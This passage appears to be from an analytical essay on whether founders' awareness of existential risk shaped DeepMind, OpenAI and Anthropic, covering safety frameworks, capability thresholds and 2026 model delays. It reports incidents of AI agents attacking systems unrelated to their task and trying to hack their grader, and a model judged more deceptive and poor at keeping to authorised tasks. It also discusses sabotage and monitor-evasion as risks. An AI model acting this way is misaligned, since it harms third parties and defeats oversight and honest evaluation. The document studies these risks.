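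The next set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will be better evidence of who understands AI progress than of who is right about extinction. Superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI will not cause human extinction by 2100, and experts gave 97%. If it does not, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1.

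## AI companies founded with existential risk in mind

Several founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, thought the technology they set out to build could end in catastrophe. Their companies are therefore the largest real-world test of whether knowing about a danger changes what researchers do. The test is imperfect because there are no otherwise identical companies, with founders who had never thought about extinction, to compare them with.

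### What the founders said

Shane Legg discussed the danger in his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, two years before he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of engineered pathogens. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the period soon after AI reached human level, and added that nobody had a good estimate.

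Sam Altman wrote in a blog post in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May, in an email that later became public through a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December, Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit. Altman used as a reason to start the argument that researchers usually give for not stopping, which is that somebody else will do the work anyway.

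Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. The paper dealt with accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to, and argued that people could usefully study such problems without invoking extreme scenarios. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the risks made him question whether to work in the field at all. He decided that their size depended on the choices of the people who built AI, so he concentrated on how to build it. He published this account days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it is weaker evidence of the founders' motives than what Legg and Altman wrote at the time.

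These people noticed the danger at a stage like the one when the virus group could still have picked another research question. They all chose to build AI and to influence how it developed.

### Geoffrey Hinton's later alarm

Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, in the 1970s, and one of his students, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI. In May 2023, aged 75, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

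Hinton had already considered the danger by 2015. An article in *The New Yorker* that year describes a conversation in which he said that political systems would use advanced AI to terrorise people, though he did not expect it before 2070. Nick Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". By 2023, he had mainly changed his estimate of how soon the danger might arrive.

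By then, companies around the world were using methods Hinton had helped to develop, and he could do little except warn people. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself by thinking that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The founders had taken the danger more seriously earlier on. They also carried on with their work, but unlike Hinton they controlled organisations and could write rules for them.

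### Two readings of what awareness did

On the hopeful reading, the founders' awareness produced safety research, published limits and delays that less worried people would not have accepted. Amodei calls Anthropic's version of this a "Race to the Top". A careful company that succeeds shows its rivals that they can be careful and succeed too. It also publishes safety methods for them to copy and attracts staff who care about safety. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

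On the other reading, awareness of existential risk drew talented people and a great deal of money into a race. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build advanced AI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company. Worry about how others might build AI therefore helped to create two more developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei accepts part of this criticism, since his strategy works best for the leading company and being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's rivals then join both the race towards safety and the race towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate.

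Some of these companies' achievements can be seen both as making AI safer and as speeding up its development. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a way to train AI from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI presented it as a step towards safe AI. It later used the same approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 set off a rush of investment.

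The readings do make different predictions:

| Situation | If awareness mainly made companies careful | If awareness mainly fed a race |
|---|---|---|
| A safety promise becomes expensive | The company keeps it | The company weakens it |
| A new model looks dangerous | The company delays it, even if rivals gain | The company delays it only when this costs little |
| One company adopts a safeguard | Rivals copy it | Rivals ignore it and try to get ahead |
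| Computing power grows | A rising share goes to safety | Nearly all of it goes to more capable models |

Even a company that passed all four tests might have brought the danger forward by several years. To judge whether it did, historians would have to estimate how quickly AI would have advanced without the company, for instance by asking what its early staff and investors would otherwise have done.

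The last row is easier to check. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that companies publish how they allocate computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well staff oversee AI agents. The hopeful reading would gain support if a company slowed its capability research and moved the computing power to safety, but much less if it announced a slowdown without changing the allocation.

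### Which capabilities trigger which safeguards

All three companies have published safety frameworks, which link dangerous abilities in a model to the precautions those abilities call for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect in July. It covers four capabilities:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan, in outline |
|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Filter dangerous requests, control who is exempt from the filters, and guard against theft of the model |
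| Replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detecting the threat |
| Carrying out sabotage from a position of trust, for example while helping to train the next model | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, how staff monitor it and the overall risk |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Log all critical development work, search the logs for problems, test models' behaviour and strengthen security |

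The fourth capability is the most closely connected with existential risk, because AI that improves its successors could make the other dangers arrive very quickly. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubled, to two years' worth in one, and AI was plausibly a substantial cause. If a normal year's improvements were equivalent to nine times as much computing power, a doubled year's would be equivalent to about 81 times as much.

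In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady rate of progress would not cross the second threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because it wants the threshold to identify the start of runaway improvement. But a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without crossing it. It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of it, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

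OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that could greatly help people cause severe harm in known ways counts as "High" and needs safeguards before release. One that could create entirely new ways to cause such harm counts as "Critical" and needs safeguards during development as well. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises OpenAI for covering the danger that AI used internally might act against the company's wishes. But the commentator doubts that the framework commits OpenAI to much, because it does not specify how confident the company must be that a safeguard works.

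Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. The April version combines the danger of AI acting against its developers' wishes with that of AI accelerating its own development. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version raises the security standard but still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

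### When the checks happen

A framework can be careful about the right dangers and still apply too late. The table shows when Anthropic's main commitments apply.

| Stage | Commitment | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Work towards published safety goals. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, delay further development until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Anticipatory reflection |
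| During development | Log critical work and use AI to look for dangerous behaviour or faulty training | Anticipatory reflection, if staff change the work as a result |
| Internal use | Publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model already in use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones | After-the-fact assessment |
| Public release | Publish an analysis when the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | After-the-fact assessment |
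| Every three to six months | Publish a report on the risks of current models and whether their benefits justify them | After-the-fact assessment |

The 30-day rule comes very late for an AI system that might sabotage its developers, because the danger begins when staff first give it access to the company's computers. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards apply during development only if somebody notices that a model may have reached the Critical level. Google DeepMind says on its website that it checks models throughout their life, and in September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

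The thresholds are a form of anticipatory reflection, because the companies wrote most of them before any model had crossed them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example. In August, OpenAI tested Astra, an upcoming model, and announced within days that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model. OpenAI had already built the model when it learned this, but because the threshold was in place, it knew what the result meant and what it was supposed to do next.

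In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it offered rewards for doing so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and the deadline beforehand.

In the same month, however, Anthropic weakened its most important promise. Under its earlier policy, it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace,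 and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. OpenAI's framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

The race reading predicts this, and Anthropic made the change before the situation it feared had arisen. Its argument is reasonable for one company but self-fulfilling if every company uses it. But Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause for any reason, and two later decisions showed that it would sometimes use this freedom.

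### Models that the companies held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. These organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei's later statement that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

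The restriction supports the hopeful reading because it was costly. However, Anthropic had already built the model and was deciding who could have it, which resembles the choices the virus group faces once its paper is ready. The danger was also immediate and would have affected Anthropic's own customers, so a distant or disputed danger would have been a harder test.

In the year's best-known accident, which also involved the AI company Hugging Face, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his September call to slow down: this accident, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

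Amodei had worried about AI for a decade by then, so recent events seem to have moved him more than the general argument did. He defends the timing by writing that when thousands of people called for a pause in 2023, the models were too simple for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, and studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for laws, security and agreements between companies, which also take years to develop and did not depend on having better models.

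OpenAI's conduct that month was mixed. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the day OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down. Later in September, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models to improve safety and security. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

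On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This assessment came after the model had been developed, and it worked. A company that cared only about winning would have been tempted to release the model anyway. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

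### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In the clearest case of a company acting before training, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next base model from November to January to give itself time to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November.

*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one. In October, before its shares began trading, Anthropic had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models in September and November as usual. Its share price rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement. An index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise the delay caused. Still, investors apparently did not consider six weeks a serious loss. The delay was probably real, since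 false statements to investors carry legal penalties, but it may have cost Anthropic too little to show which of the two readings is right.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research, though it can use the model for safety work during that time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this wait absurdly short. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop.

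A fixed wait slows progress more when models follow one another quickly. An extra 14 days slows progress by about 7% if each new model takes 180 days to develop, and by about 32% if each takes 30 days. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. The rule would therefore matter most if AI could build its own successor in a few days, but even then a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, far too many for people to examine properly.

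The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the US Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days between generations of AI, which would allow about four to six generations a year. This longer wait would be a much more serious limit, but so far it is only a proposal.

Amodei answers critics who want the companies to stop with a broader argument that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that people would lose great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. This promise is difficult to test because he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

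He committed Anthropic to one of his proposals, giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. This is what the "Race to the Top" predicts. Governments have been harder to persuade. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump at first rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that President Xi described the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

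### Leaving or staying

Some employees concluded that the companies' awareness of existential risk had not led to enough change. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he considered current models low-risk. Both took extinction seriously, but only Coxon left, so awareness alone does not determine what people do.

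By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Whether that is good advice depends largely on who replaces the people who leave. If a company can easily hire equally careful staff, a resignation has little effect on it, though it may still alert the public. If the company cannot, the resignation might slow it down, but could also leave nobody willing to report that a model has failed its tests. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only because people inside had tested it and managers listened to them. But respected safety researchers can also make a dangerous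 project look responsible and attract others to it.

Anthropic's policy gives worried staff some options short of resigning. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees must receive the complete risk reports. The company also says it will not use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These rules would help a researcher who privately notices a danger, but they do not give that person power to stop a project. The chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision.

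Outside criticism of Anthropic continued as it prepared to go public. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report based on a *Financial Times* article, said the company had activated part of its scaling policy. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on existential risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

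### A limit on how capable AI may become

In their November article, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. In response to the argument that companies should slow down on their own, they wrote that the most cautious company falls behind without shared standards.

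They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first and largest stage of training. Developers often report this as "loss", where lower means better prediction. Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures shortly before, although doing so gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for success. The Chinese report IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores on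 an index of general capability:

| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 was much more capable. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the strongest model in the table. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure. A limit on the first stage, he warned, would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in ways nobody intended. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors, and a waiting period before companies use a new model to develop the next one.

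Both companies gave away commercially valuable information, which fits the hopeful reading. But Altman and Brockman did not say at what figure OpenAI would have to stop, and each company would benefit from a measure that restricted its rivals first.

Developers can estimate a model's loss before training it, which they can't do with most of Kaplan's alternatives. Kaplan and his colleagues showed in 2020 how to predict loss from the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power. A limit based on loss could therefore stop a dangerous model before anyone built it. Tests of a finished model are more accurate, but by then the company's staff may already be using it.
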